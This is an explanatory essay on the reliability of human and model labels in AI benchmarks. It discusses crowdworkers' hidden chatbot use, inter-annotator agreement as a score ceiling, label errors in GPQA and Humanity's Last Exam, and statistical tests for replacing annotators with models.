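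Zhao and colleagues chose models from different companies to reduce the risk of shared mistakes. This is sensible, but both models had the same instructions, which told them to prefer "correct" if they were still unsure about a sound after listening again. Models that follow this rule will tend to mark the same faint errors as correct, and those traces will enter the group with the least human review.

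Gemini-3-Flash, one of the 11 models tested on the benchmark, is from the same family as one of the labellers. It had the highest overall score, 67.9 against 63.2 for the next best. It may simply be the strongest of the 11, but scores on traces that people had labelled without seeing any model's verdict would be better evidence of that.

### Experts who read a model's report

Professional translators also revise their labels after seeing a model's, though less completely than the crowdworkers did. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (October 2026) report a small study of 600 passages translated from English into Russian. Experts first marked errors on their own, then marked the same passages again after reading a report that combined the findings of several models.

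| | Errors per passage | Major errors per passage | Accuracy score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts before the report | 5.60 | 1.00 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| The same experts after it | 7.04 | 1.11 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| The report itself | 8.09 | 0.78 | 60.2 | 59.7 |

The experts' error count moved more than halfway towards the report's, but their accuracy score moved only about a quarter of the way. They also marked more major errors than before, although the report listed fewer than they had first marked. This suggests they used the report to find possible errors and then judged the severity for themselves.

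Some of the increase might have happened without the report, because people who read a translation twice will usually notice more. A group that marked the passages twice without help would have shown how much. A separate group of experts, who had the report from the start, marked 6.00 errors per passage. They may have been more lenient, or they may have searched less because they relied on the report. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures how annotators revised their labels, not whether the revisions were correct.

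### The case for assistance

Unaided experts miss many errors. On another set of translations, one of Popov and colleagues' experts marked on average only about 47% of the errors that another expert had marked. Some of that gap is a difference of opinion, but a model could still point out many real errors. Cecil and Freedman's model found such errors in medical answers, flagging passages that the first annotators had accepted. In a simpler case from *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a remark reveals about the speaker, annotators had not applied the label "vegetarian" to the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", and a model caught the omission.

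Suggestions can also save time. *AnnoABSA* (2026) tested software for labelling opinions in text and found that suggestions cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, or about 30%. The test had only eight pairs of measurements, and speed is a benefit only if annotators still check the suggestions. Annotators who do check may save little time on reasoning traces. To confirm that step 4 is the first wrong step, they have to read steps 1 to 3 as carefully as they would without help.

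Teams can keep much of the benefit of model suggestions by changing when and how annotators see them. *WhoSaidIt* showed annotators the model's output only after they had recorded their own judgement. Each item therefore has an unaided label, which the team can use to calculate agreement and score models, and a revised label that may be more accurate. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, shows reviewers two conflicting model outputs, so they have to choose instead of just approving. That should make them less likely to defer to a single answer, but it can't expose a mistake that both models make.

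### Undisclosed use of chatbots

The best-known estimate of undisclosed help from language models dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and estimated that chatbots had helped to write 33–46% of the workers' summaries. The estimate came from only 46 summaries by 44 workers, and summarising is a tedious task that chatbots do well, so workers paid per item had a strong reason to use one.

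Later estimates of chatbot use vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of it, such as copied questions and pasted answers. They suspected chatbot use by 8% of the roughly 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the roughly 50 on Mechanical Turk. Many of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or using several accounts.

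The latest measurement is much more direct. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once, but only 1% of submissions were affected, with no detectable increase over three years. 21 of the workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions, and the published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT for only 5% or 6% of their submissions.

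The true rate for Prolific could be higher or lower. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the measured rate, but most also used other chatbots that the study could not observe. A language model decided which chats had supplied an answer, and its decisions agreed with the lead author's at a kappa of 0.76 on 100 submissions.

The average of 1% is reassuring for ordinary surveys, but less so for a reasoning benchmark, because longer and better-paid submissions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, and checking a solution usually takes longer and pays more. About half of the affected submissions included fixed-form answers, such as a choice or a number. Prolific's detector for chatbot text does not cover these answers, and a label such as "step 4" contains no prose for it to check.

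### Countermeasures

Asking people not to use chatbots seems to help a little. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up with 720 Prolific workers that combined a direct request with showing the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. Current chatbots can read images, so that obstacle is now much weaker. Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, and suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people per group, that is a difference of four people and could easily be chance.

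Blocking copy and paste is less promising. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using chatbots, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) disabled copying for a labelling task on the same platform and still rejected 49.2% of submissions for poor work. Blocking also prevents researchers from checking for pasted text, one of the best signs of chatbot use.

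A written request not to use AI may also stop some AI agents that fill in forms by themselves. In Xu and Malkin's February 2026 tests of surveys that included this request, Claude's browser agent refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's completed the survey 7 times out of 30. Newer agents may behave differently.

Workers currently risk little by ignoring such requests. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 submissions in which a worker had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions and the researchers had decided whether to pay. The researchers paid for all 60. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across many projects, which makes sense because a few workers account for most of the use.

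A benchmark team could also run its items through several popular chatbots before recruiting annotators, and record each chatbot's wrong labels. An annotator who repeats one chatbot's mistakes on many items has probably been using it. One shared mistake is weak evidence, because people and chatbots can miss the same flawed step. The method also becomes less useful as chatbots make fewer mistakes.

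## Human agreement as a limit on what a model can score

If annotators miss a flawed step, the reference label for that step is wrong, and a model that correctly flags the flaw loses a point. Researchers therefore want to know how high a score can go before it stops reflecting better reasoning. Many estimate this limit from how often annotators agree. Agreement can support such an estimate, but only with assumptions about annotators' mistakes that researchers cannot confirm from the labels alone.

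### From agreement to accuracy

The simplest case is a yes-or-no label, such as whether a step is correct. Let two annotators each be right with probability p, and let their mistakes be independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

A = p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. Someone who knows only the agreement can solve for the accuracy:

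p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For A = 0.82, this gives an accuracy of 0.9. The second solution, 0.1, would mean that each annotator is wrong 90% of the time, and researchers usually rule it out by assuming that annotators do better than chance. With more than two labels, two annotators can both be wrong and still disagree, so the second term of the first formula shrinks.

A majority vote is more accurate than a single annotator. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right another 24.3%, so the majority label is right 97.2% of the time. With two possible labels, any two of these annotators agree only 82% of the time, so majority labels can be very good even when agreement is at that level.

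All of this assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If 10% of the steps instead mislead every annotator, and each annotator is independently right on eight-ninths of the rest, agreement hardly changes but the labels are much worse.

| | Independent mistakes | Some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator is right | 90% | 80% |
| Two annotators agree | 82% | 82% |
| All three annotators agree | 73% | 73% |
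| The majority of three is right | 97% | 87% |

Adding the third annotator does not reveal the difference. Without assuming independence, we can infer very little about accuracy from 82% agreement. Exactly one of the two annotators is right on each item where they disagree, so their average accuracy is at most 91% (82% plus half of 18%) and could in principle be as low as 9%. The same caution applies to BIG-Bench Mistake's alphas near 1.

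### A perfect model, a competent person and a second annotator

A model that always gives the true answer matches every correct reference label and none of the wrong ones. Its score is therefore 1 minus the label error rate, or 97.2% if the labels are majority votes by three independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time. A less accurate model can score higher if it repeats the annotators' mistakes.

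The human ceiling, the score expected of a competent person, is lower and depends on what that person's labels are compared with.

| Compared with | An annotator who is right 90% of the time | A perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| One other annotator | 82% | 90% |
| The majority of three other annotators | 88% | 97% |
| A majority of three that includes her own vote | 91% | 97% |

The table shows why a model can score above the 82% in the first row, the usual agreement figure, though people often treat it as the maximum. A perfect model agrees with a single annotator more often than a second annotator does, because the model makes no mistakes of its own. Even a single annotator can exceed 82% when compared with a majority or adjudicated label. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, ran simulations in which models scored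 higher than the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators were noisy and followed different standards. They also cite earlier evidence that many real systems had done so. By the same reasoning, a better judge than the *TASTE* researchers could exceed the benchmark's 77%.

Beating people on such a comparison is still weak evidence that a model has better judgement. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) recommends simulating the true labels and a realistic human's answers to find the highest score a dataset can support. A model that scores above that limit may be better than people, or it may have learned the noise in the labels. The paper concluded that scores on one common dataset for detecting controversy had already reached the limit.

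*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on a model's true accuracy. This makes sense if the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time scores about 92.5% against labels that are right 97.2% of the time. But a model trained on similar people's labels may well share their mistakes, and its score can then be higher than its true accuracy.

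### GPQA and its 74%

The team behind the science benchmark GPQA used expert agreement as a ceiling on model scores. Experts answered four-option questions written by others in their field, and across all the questions the team collected, they chose the stored answer 65% of the time. In the NYU post on GPQA's costs, co-creator David Rein explains that the team adjusted this figure to 74% after reading the experts' responses. In a quarter of the cases where an expert had chosen a different answer, the expert described having made a mistake, and a quarter of the remaining 35% is about nine points.

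*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the 74% as the accuracy after discounting questions that experts found flawed. According to Rein, the team instead discounted the experts' own mistakes, so the flawed questions are among the remaining 26%.

Rein proposes 74% as the ceiling for this full set, assuming that models learn to answer the sound questions before they "correctly" answer the flawed ones. Above 74%, he would stop treating differences between models as differences in scientific ability. The true share of sound questions could be higher, because some experts will have made mistakes they never recognised, or lower, because others will have matched a wrong stored answer by luck or through a shared misconception. Even if exactly 74% are sound, a model that answers all of those correctly and guesses blindly on the rest would score about 80%.

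### Why Diamond needs a different estimate

Most published GPQA scores are for Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The team kept a question only if both experts chose the writer's answer, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. It also required that at most one of three non-experts had answered correctly. The 74% figure doesn't apply to Diamond because the team had already removed most of the questions on which experts disagreed with the writer.

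The experts' accuracy on Diamond doesn't provide a ceiling either. LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark results, lists it as 81.3%. The selection rule required at least one of two experts to be right on every question, which by itself guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50%. An expert who played no part in the selection might do better or worse.

Rein puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, and thinks the true figure is near the top of that range because experts probably seldom choose the stored answer for the wrong reason. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 74% of the collected questions are sound, two experts answer each one independently, and the team keeps only the questions on which both match the stored answer. If experts match it on a quarter of the flawed questions, as they would by guessing, about 97% of the selected questions are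 sound. If they match it on half of the flawed questions because they share the writers' misconceptions, only about 85% are.

Later checks point to a figure between those two. LabIndex reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates about 8% of Diamond's questions may be invalid and at least 90% are valid. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* summarises a check of GPQA and two other benchmarks, which found formatting errors, wrong stored answers or several valid answers in up to 12% of the questions. Leading models scored about 98% on the cleaned versions. Both accounts are second-hand. Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to Diamond because the 12% is the upper end for three benchmarks.

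### Scores above the ceiling

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when GPQA came out. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May. On 1 September 2026, the best model in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) scored 95.45%, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists an October result of 96.4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

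If 8% of the questions are invalid, about 182 of the 198 are sound. A model that answered all of those correctly and guessed on the other 16 would score about 94% on average. The leading models now score slightly above that. Perhaps fewer questions are invalid than Epoch AI estimated, or the models have seen some of the answers in training. Rein suggests that models may instead learn to predict question writers' mistakes. A writer may rely on a common misconception or make an obvious typing error, and a model that recognises it can choose the answer the writer intended.

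One of Rein's examples is a physics question about noise in a quantum state. The question attributes certain operators to the state when they belong to the process that changes it, and one formula in the stored answer is wrong. A physicist told Rein that the intended option was still recognisable from the mathematical conditions a correct answer has to meet. Recognising it takes a good deal of physics, so a score above the ceiling can partly reflect real ability. But a score of 96% also reflects the model's skill at guessing what the writer meant, so it can't be read simply as the share of hard science questions the model can answer.

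With only 198 questions, small differences near the top mean little. A score of 95% has a 95% confidence interval of about three points either way. The first and fourth models on Vals AI's list are two questions apart. The standard errors Epoch AI reports for eight models released up to 2025 are 2 to 3.2 points, so their confidence intervals are even wider.

### A benchmark with one main rater

A physicist could at least show GPQA's stored answers to be right or wrong. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that no accepted method can settle, such as problems in ethics and decision theory. Each item is a critique of a short argument. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 for overall quality and on six other scales, including strength, correctness and clarity.

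One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of the argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a poor objection because the premise only reports a belief. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave it 0.9.

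Cooper and colleagues measure such gaps with a loss, where 0 means identical ratings. When the human rater found a critique reasonably clear, half of the loss comes from the difference in overall scores and a fifth from strength multiplied by centrality, which is how much the critique's target matters to the argument. The remaining scales make up the rest. Against Emery Cooper's ratings, Opus 4 has a loss of 0.73 on this critique, while Chi Nguyen, the rater who gave 0.05, has a loss of 0.045.

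The dataset has 1,458 ratings of 951 critiques, and Cooper gave 946 of the ratings. To find out how low a loss could reasonably go, four raters scored the same 52 critiques and two others scored some of them. They first rated without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed them for seven to eight hours in meetings and for more time in writing. They were told to change a rating only for reasons about the arguments. Cooper and colleagues treat the average of the final ratings as an approximation of the truth. By that standard, a perfect rater would have a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's initial ratings and 0.079 against the ratings she had double-checked before the discussion.

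GPT-5, the best model tested, has a reported loss of 0.208. This is not directly comparable to 0.079 because it was calculated on a different set, the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, and uses Cooper's first ratings. The table lists the comparisons separately.

| Critiques | Labels | Human figure | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 209 | Cooper's first ratings | 0.139 (Oesterheld) | 0.208 |
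| 52 | Cooper's first ratings | 0.126 (final average) | 0.206 |
| 52 | Cooper's checked ratings | 0.079 (final average) | Not reported |
| 52 | Final average | 0.081 to 0.127 (individuals' first ratings) | 0.169 |

Better labels lower GPT-5's loss but widen its measured gap from a perfect rater. Against Cooper's first ratings, GPT-5's loss is 0.08 higher than a perfect rater's would be. Against the final average, where a perfect rater's loss is zero by definition, it is 0.169 higher, so noise in the first ratings hid about half of the gap. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were getting close to expert performance but had not reached it. GPT-5 is from August 2025, and newer models may have reached that level.

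Because Emery Cooper was the main rater, the benchmark largely measures how closely a model agrees with her. This keeps the standard fairly consistent across hundreds of critiques. But her first ratings were about 0.123 from the final average, one of the largest gaps among the six raters, perhaps partly because she had scored many of the critiques under earlier versions of the rubric. A model that learned her habits could score below 0.126 against her ratings without judging arguments any better.

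Discussion settled most of the large disagreements, but three remained, including one about how compelling a thought experiment was. On items like that, a single rater's intuition becomes the label. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest models. This catches mistakes, but not those she shares with the models, so it may slightly inflate the models' scores.

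### Leaving one annotator out

The last row of that table favours the human raters, because each person's first rating is compared with an average that includes their own revised rating, while GPT-5's ratings are not part of that average. A fair comparison would remove one rater, average the others, and score both that rater and GPT-5 against the result. Repeating this for every rater would give a range of human scores to compare with the model's.

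Even a fair comparison between a model and an annotator needs a confidence interval, preferably for the difference in their scores, since both judged the same items. Bootstrapping over the items can provide one, but it doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of annotators. Three annotators are a tiny sample of the people who could have done the work.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating agreement between a model and people from few labelled items. The method chooses a sample on which the model agrees with other models about as much as it does on the whole set, and people then label that sample. On average, this cut the estimation error by 18.7% compared with random sampling. It works only if a sample that is typical of the model's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

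### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses leave-one-out comparison to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. It recommends at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. Suppose three experts, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and a model each judge whether 100 solutions are valid.

1. Leave Ana out. For each solution, count how many of the other two annotators agree with Ana and how many agree with the model.
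2. Record who is closer to Ben and Cleo. There is a tie whenever Ana and the model give the same label, and also whenever Ben and Cleo disagree. Say that 80 solutions are ties, Ana is closer on 12 and the model is closer on 8.
3. Calculate how often each does at least as well as the other, counting ties for both. This is 92% for Ana and 88% for the model.
4. Test whether Ana's lead of four points is significantly smaller than a margin, ε, which represents the savings from using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
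5. Repeat this with Ben and then Cleo left out, and correct for having run three tests. The model passes if it "wins" against at least half of the annotators.

In this example, the test statistic for Ana is (0.04 − 0.20)/0.045, or about −3.6, so the model wins easily. With a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would not have won (p = 0.09). The 95% interval for Ana's lead, about −5 to 13 points, is more informative than the verdict. A model can win even when the annotator was closer to her colleagues more often than the model was. A pass therefore means the model is good enough for its price, given the chosen margin.

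The margin is largest for experts because their time costs the most. That is reasonable for a team on a budget but awkward for a benchmark of reasoning, where experts' labels matter most. Calderon and colleagues set the margin to zero and use known correct answers when testing whether a model is better than people. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam where three people score 80, 80 and 20, so it beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

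Their experiments covered six models and ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. In MT-Bench, experts compare chatbot answers on subjects including reasoning, mathematics and coding. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

### What the test assumes

The test uses the remaining annotators' labels as a substitute for the correct answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for unordered labels, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible result. If only one annotator notices a missing case in a proof, her correct label therefore lowers her score. They also warn that researchers could make a model look good by choosing weak annotators, and ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how much they agreed.

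Rare labels cause more trouble for reasoning traces. Suppose all three annotators mark the same 5 of 100 steps as wrong, and a model accepts every step. The model ties on 95 steps and loses on 5, so each annotator leads by five points. The model passes even with a margin of 0.1, although it found no errors. Calderon and colleagues saw something similar in ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model that passed gave it about as often. The researchers suggest weighting the items so that each label counts equally. In the example, each annotator would then lead by 50 points, and the model would fail.

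Some of the strongest criticism of the test comes from a team that includes all three of its creators. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) object to its fixed margins and its requirement that the same annotators label every item. The original method does tolerate missing labels, which occurred in several of its datasets, but it requires a record of who gave each label and works best with at least 30 items per annotator. Crowdsourced datasets often don't meet those conditions.

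Their replacement compares panels instead of individual people. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and swaps one for the model's label. The model passes if the swap reduces Krippendorff's alpha by no more than a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1. If the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha has to be reliably above 0.56. The model that accepts every step would fail this test without any weighting, because the annotators' alpha is 1 and so no reduction is allowed.

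In simulations with known true labels and 200 items, the new test accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. At any given rate of wrong acceptances, it accepted more of the better models than the original test did. One real dataset, of labelled photographs, also had independent correct answers, and on it the new test accepted 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

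Across 20 datasets, models passed the test in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass if human agreement is low enough. They also acknowledge that the test cannot detect mistakes the model shares with the annotators.

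None of the 20 datasets involves finding the first wrong step in a solution, so a team that wants a model to do this has to run its own test of human agreement. About 100 items are often enough. Having three annotators each check 100 olympiad solutions would cost about $40,000, at 90 minutes per solution and $90 an hour.

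## When a model and the label disagree

If a model's answer differs from the reference label, either could be wrong, and the better the model is, the more often the label is wrong. A ceiling on the benchmark's total score does not show which is correct on a single question.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 10,000 yes-or-no items, 500 (5%) have a wrong label, and a model's mistakes are independent of the label errors. The model and the label disagree on an item when exactly one of them is wrong.

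| Model's accuracy | Only the model is wrong | Only the label is wrong | Label errors as a share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
| 90% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 99% | 95 | 495 | 84% |

If e is the share of wrong labels and p is the model's accuracy, the last column, the share of disagreements that are label errors, is ep / (ep + (1 − e)(1 − p)). It is one half when the model is as accurate as the labels, even if their errors aren't independent, because shared mistakes reduce the counts of label errors and model errors equally. For the other models, shared mistakes change the result. If the 80% model repeated 300 of the 500 label errors, only 11% of the disagreements would be label errors.

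If the labels and a model are each right 95% of the time, the labels are right on only half of the 950 items where the two disagree. Average agreement between annotators is therefore a poor guide to whether the labels are right on the items that a strong model "fails".

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a model picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. A panel of models flagged suspicious items in a dataset that earlier researchers had already corrected. Three lexicographers then reviewed those items independently, and a label changed only if two of them agreed. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no answer. The best model scored 95.6% on the corrected dataset, and the top three model families were statistically indistinguishable,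 so a handful of wrong labels could have decided which of them came first.

### The contest behind Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known dispute over labels concerns Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected the questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The two organizations offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

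Before writers could submit a question, several leading models had to fail it. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave feedback, and the organisers and trained experts approved the final set. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, because many questions were specialised. One question was how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. In that time, a reviewer can check that the hummingbird question is clear and has a single number as its answer, but probably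 can't check whether that number is right.

A filter like HLE's, which keeps questions that models fail, can raise the share of questions with wrong stored answers because it can't distinguish them from hard questions. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models fail 10% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, unless a model happens to make the writer's mistake. The share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 34%, even though no writer was careless or dishonest.

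Better models make the filter worse. If they failed only 2% of the sound questions, 19 sound questions would remain beside the 50 faulty ones. A review could bring the 34% back down to 5%, but reviewers would have to find 45 of the 50 wrong answers without rejecting any sound questions.

### Whether the prizes caused the errors

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that 29% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published literature. It blamed the incentives, which rewarded writers for questions that models failed, whether or not the writers' own answers were right.

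The contest's figures allow a rough estimate of how many attempts had wrong answers. Suppose that every question with a wrong answer passed the filter, and that review left the share of wrong answers unchanged. For 15% of the 13,000 surviving questions to be wrong, about 2,000 of the 70,000 attempts, or 3%, must have had wrong answers. For 29% to be wrong, just over 5% must have. Specialists writing very difficult questions could easily make that many honest mistakes. If review removed some faulty questions, the starting rate must have been higher, but it would still be unremarkable.

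Incentives may have added to the errors, though the errors could have occurred without them. Writers got nothing for a question that was too easy, but they could get a prize and a place on the paper for one whose official answer was wrong. They could also keep editing a question until the models failed, and an edit that introduced a mistake would end that process. When the organisers looked for common kinds of imprecise question, they used a writer's low acceptance rate as one warning sign, which fits the idea that some people submitted many questions with little care.

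The rule that models must fail each question almost certainly contributed to the errors, both as a filter and as an incentive. The evidence that the prize money contributed is much weaker. There were only 550 prizes, so most accepted questions won nothing, and the offer of authorship could have tempted people just as much. The organisers could use their records to compare questions that passed at the first attempt with questions that writers had edited many times. They also accepted thousands of late submissions after the first release. If those carried no prizes, measuring their error rate would be a fairly direct test of the money's effect.

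### Why the estimates for HLE differ

Published error rates for HLE range from about 15% to 29%, and a reader could mistakenly take a rate of 73% from the latest re-annotation. Much of the spread comes from the teams counting different things.

| Check | Questions | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators' audit | Sample of 200, all subjects | Experts disagreed with the answer after discussion | 15.4% |
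| Creators' later review | Biology, chemistry and health | Same, with several reviewers and a reply from the author | About 18% |
| The same review, counted differently | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer disagreed | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Answer conflicted with published literature | 29% |
| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | Not accepted in its original form | 73% |

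For their own audits, HLE's creators recruited students from leading US universities to fully solve two samples of 200 questions. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with similar faults. Their 15.4% estimate for the public set came after the second. If that estimate is based on about 200 questions, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 10% to 20%.

The creators' 18% covers subjects close to FutureHouse's, and the rule for counting dissent explains most of the gap between the two figures. If one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, the 18% becomes 25%. The creators argue that this rule is too hasty, because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. That is a good reason to use several reviewers, but the creators' procedure also let question writers defend their questions, and those who are coauthors of the paper have an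 interest in winning the argument. It is hard to say whether the reviewers' added knowledge or the question writers' interest had the larger effect.

They make two further objections to checks against the literature. The first is that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, so a reviewer who looks for the best answer overall may reject a sound one. This objection is fair if the question's wording makes that clear. The second is that some answers come from contributors' own unpublished experiments. That may well be true, but it fits poorly with the creators' statement that every HLE answer is easy to verify. If only the contributor can confirm an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that gave a different one was wrong.

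### What HLE-Verified changed

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and classing 689 as uncertain. Most of their experts had master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant subjects. Two outside teams independently proposed repairs, and internal experts chose between the proposals or combined them.

Not all of the 1,143 revisions corrected a wrong answer. The team checked the question, the answer and the written solution separately, and its 19 kinds of defect include formatting mistakes and missing steps in a solution. A faulty solution does not affect a model's score if the final answer is right. Many of the 689 uncertain questions may be uncertain because of their field rather than a known fault. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and other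 subjects make up about a fifth of HLE.

The models' scores give a figure that is easier to compare with the others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on the text-only questions where the team had changed the question or the answer, and by 9.95 points on the whole text-only set. If the rest of the set stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of it. The results for four of the other six models in the table give the same share. That share is close to FutureHouse's 29% and the creators' 25%, though it covers all subjects and includes changes of wording.

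Zhai and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that wrong labels had been holding models back, and some clearly had. One stored answer placed the cause of a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye in the wrong part of the brainstem. Another gave a geometry formula that fails for small cases that are easy to work out. But the team also used models to flag questions and suggest repairs, and changing labels to match models' answers raises models' scores even where the original label was right. Having experts judge the old and new answers without knowing which was which would have provided better evidence.

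All seven models scored between 8 and 12 points higher on the revised set, and their order stayed the same except that a tie for fourth place was broken. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from about 7 points to 5. The original HLE scores were therefore reliable for ranking these models, but they considerably understated how many expert questions each model could answer.

### Finding wrong labels from models' answers

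Few teams can afford to have experts recheck every item, so most let models narrow the search. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of each question together. The chance that a model with ability θ matches the label is

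P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The floor c covers lucky guesses. The ceiling d is the chance that an extremely able model matches the label.

When an item is mislabelled, stronger models match the label less often than weaker ones, because they have found the right answer. On a correctly labelled item, even a hard one, they match it more often, so the method can separate wrong labels from hard questions. It fits each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flags the item if the fit with d at 0 explains the answers better.

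The method flagged 874 items. Of the 200 with the highest scores, 95% were mislabelled, excluding items that were a matter of opinion. Of all the flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. That 3% is roughly 550 of about 18,000 items. The flagged items include about 700 such items, so the method found a little over half of the total.

These percentages also need caution because GPT-5.4, rather than a human expert, decided whether each label was right after reading several strong models' assessments. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct label, and GPT-5.4 may well agree with them. For GPQA Diamond, which is hard to judge without expertise, Land and Bikel counted every label as correct.

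Still, many of the errors Land and Bikel show are obvious on inspection. In one item, the answer labeled better for a question about business etiquette says that women in Japan are expected to lead meetings. Many labels came from mechanical rules, such as preferring whichever response met a formatting requirement. Others came from older datasets, and new benchmarks had copied the mistakes along with the questions. Land and Bikel also cite MMLU-Redux, a re-annotation of the widely used exam benchmark MMLU, which found enough label errors to change the ranking of models.

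Wrong labels can also help test models. One model trained to predict human preferences matched 78% of the labels that the method had identified as wrong, while similar models matched 38%. It may have seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark, and its high score alone would not have revealed either problem.

### What a recheck of disagreements misses

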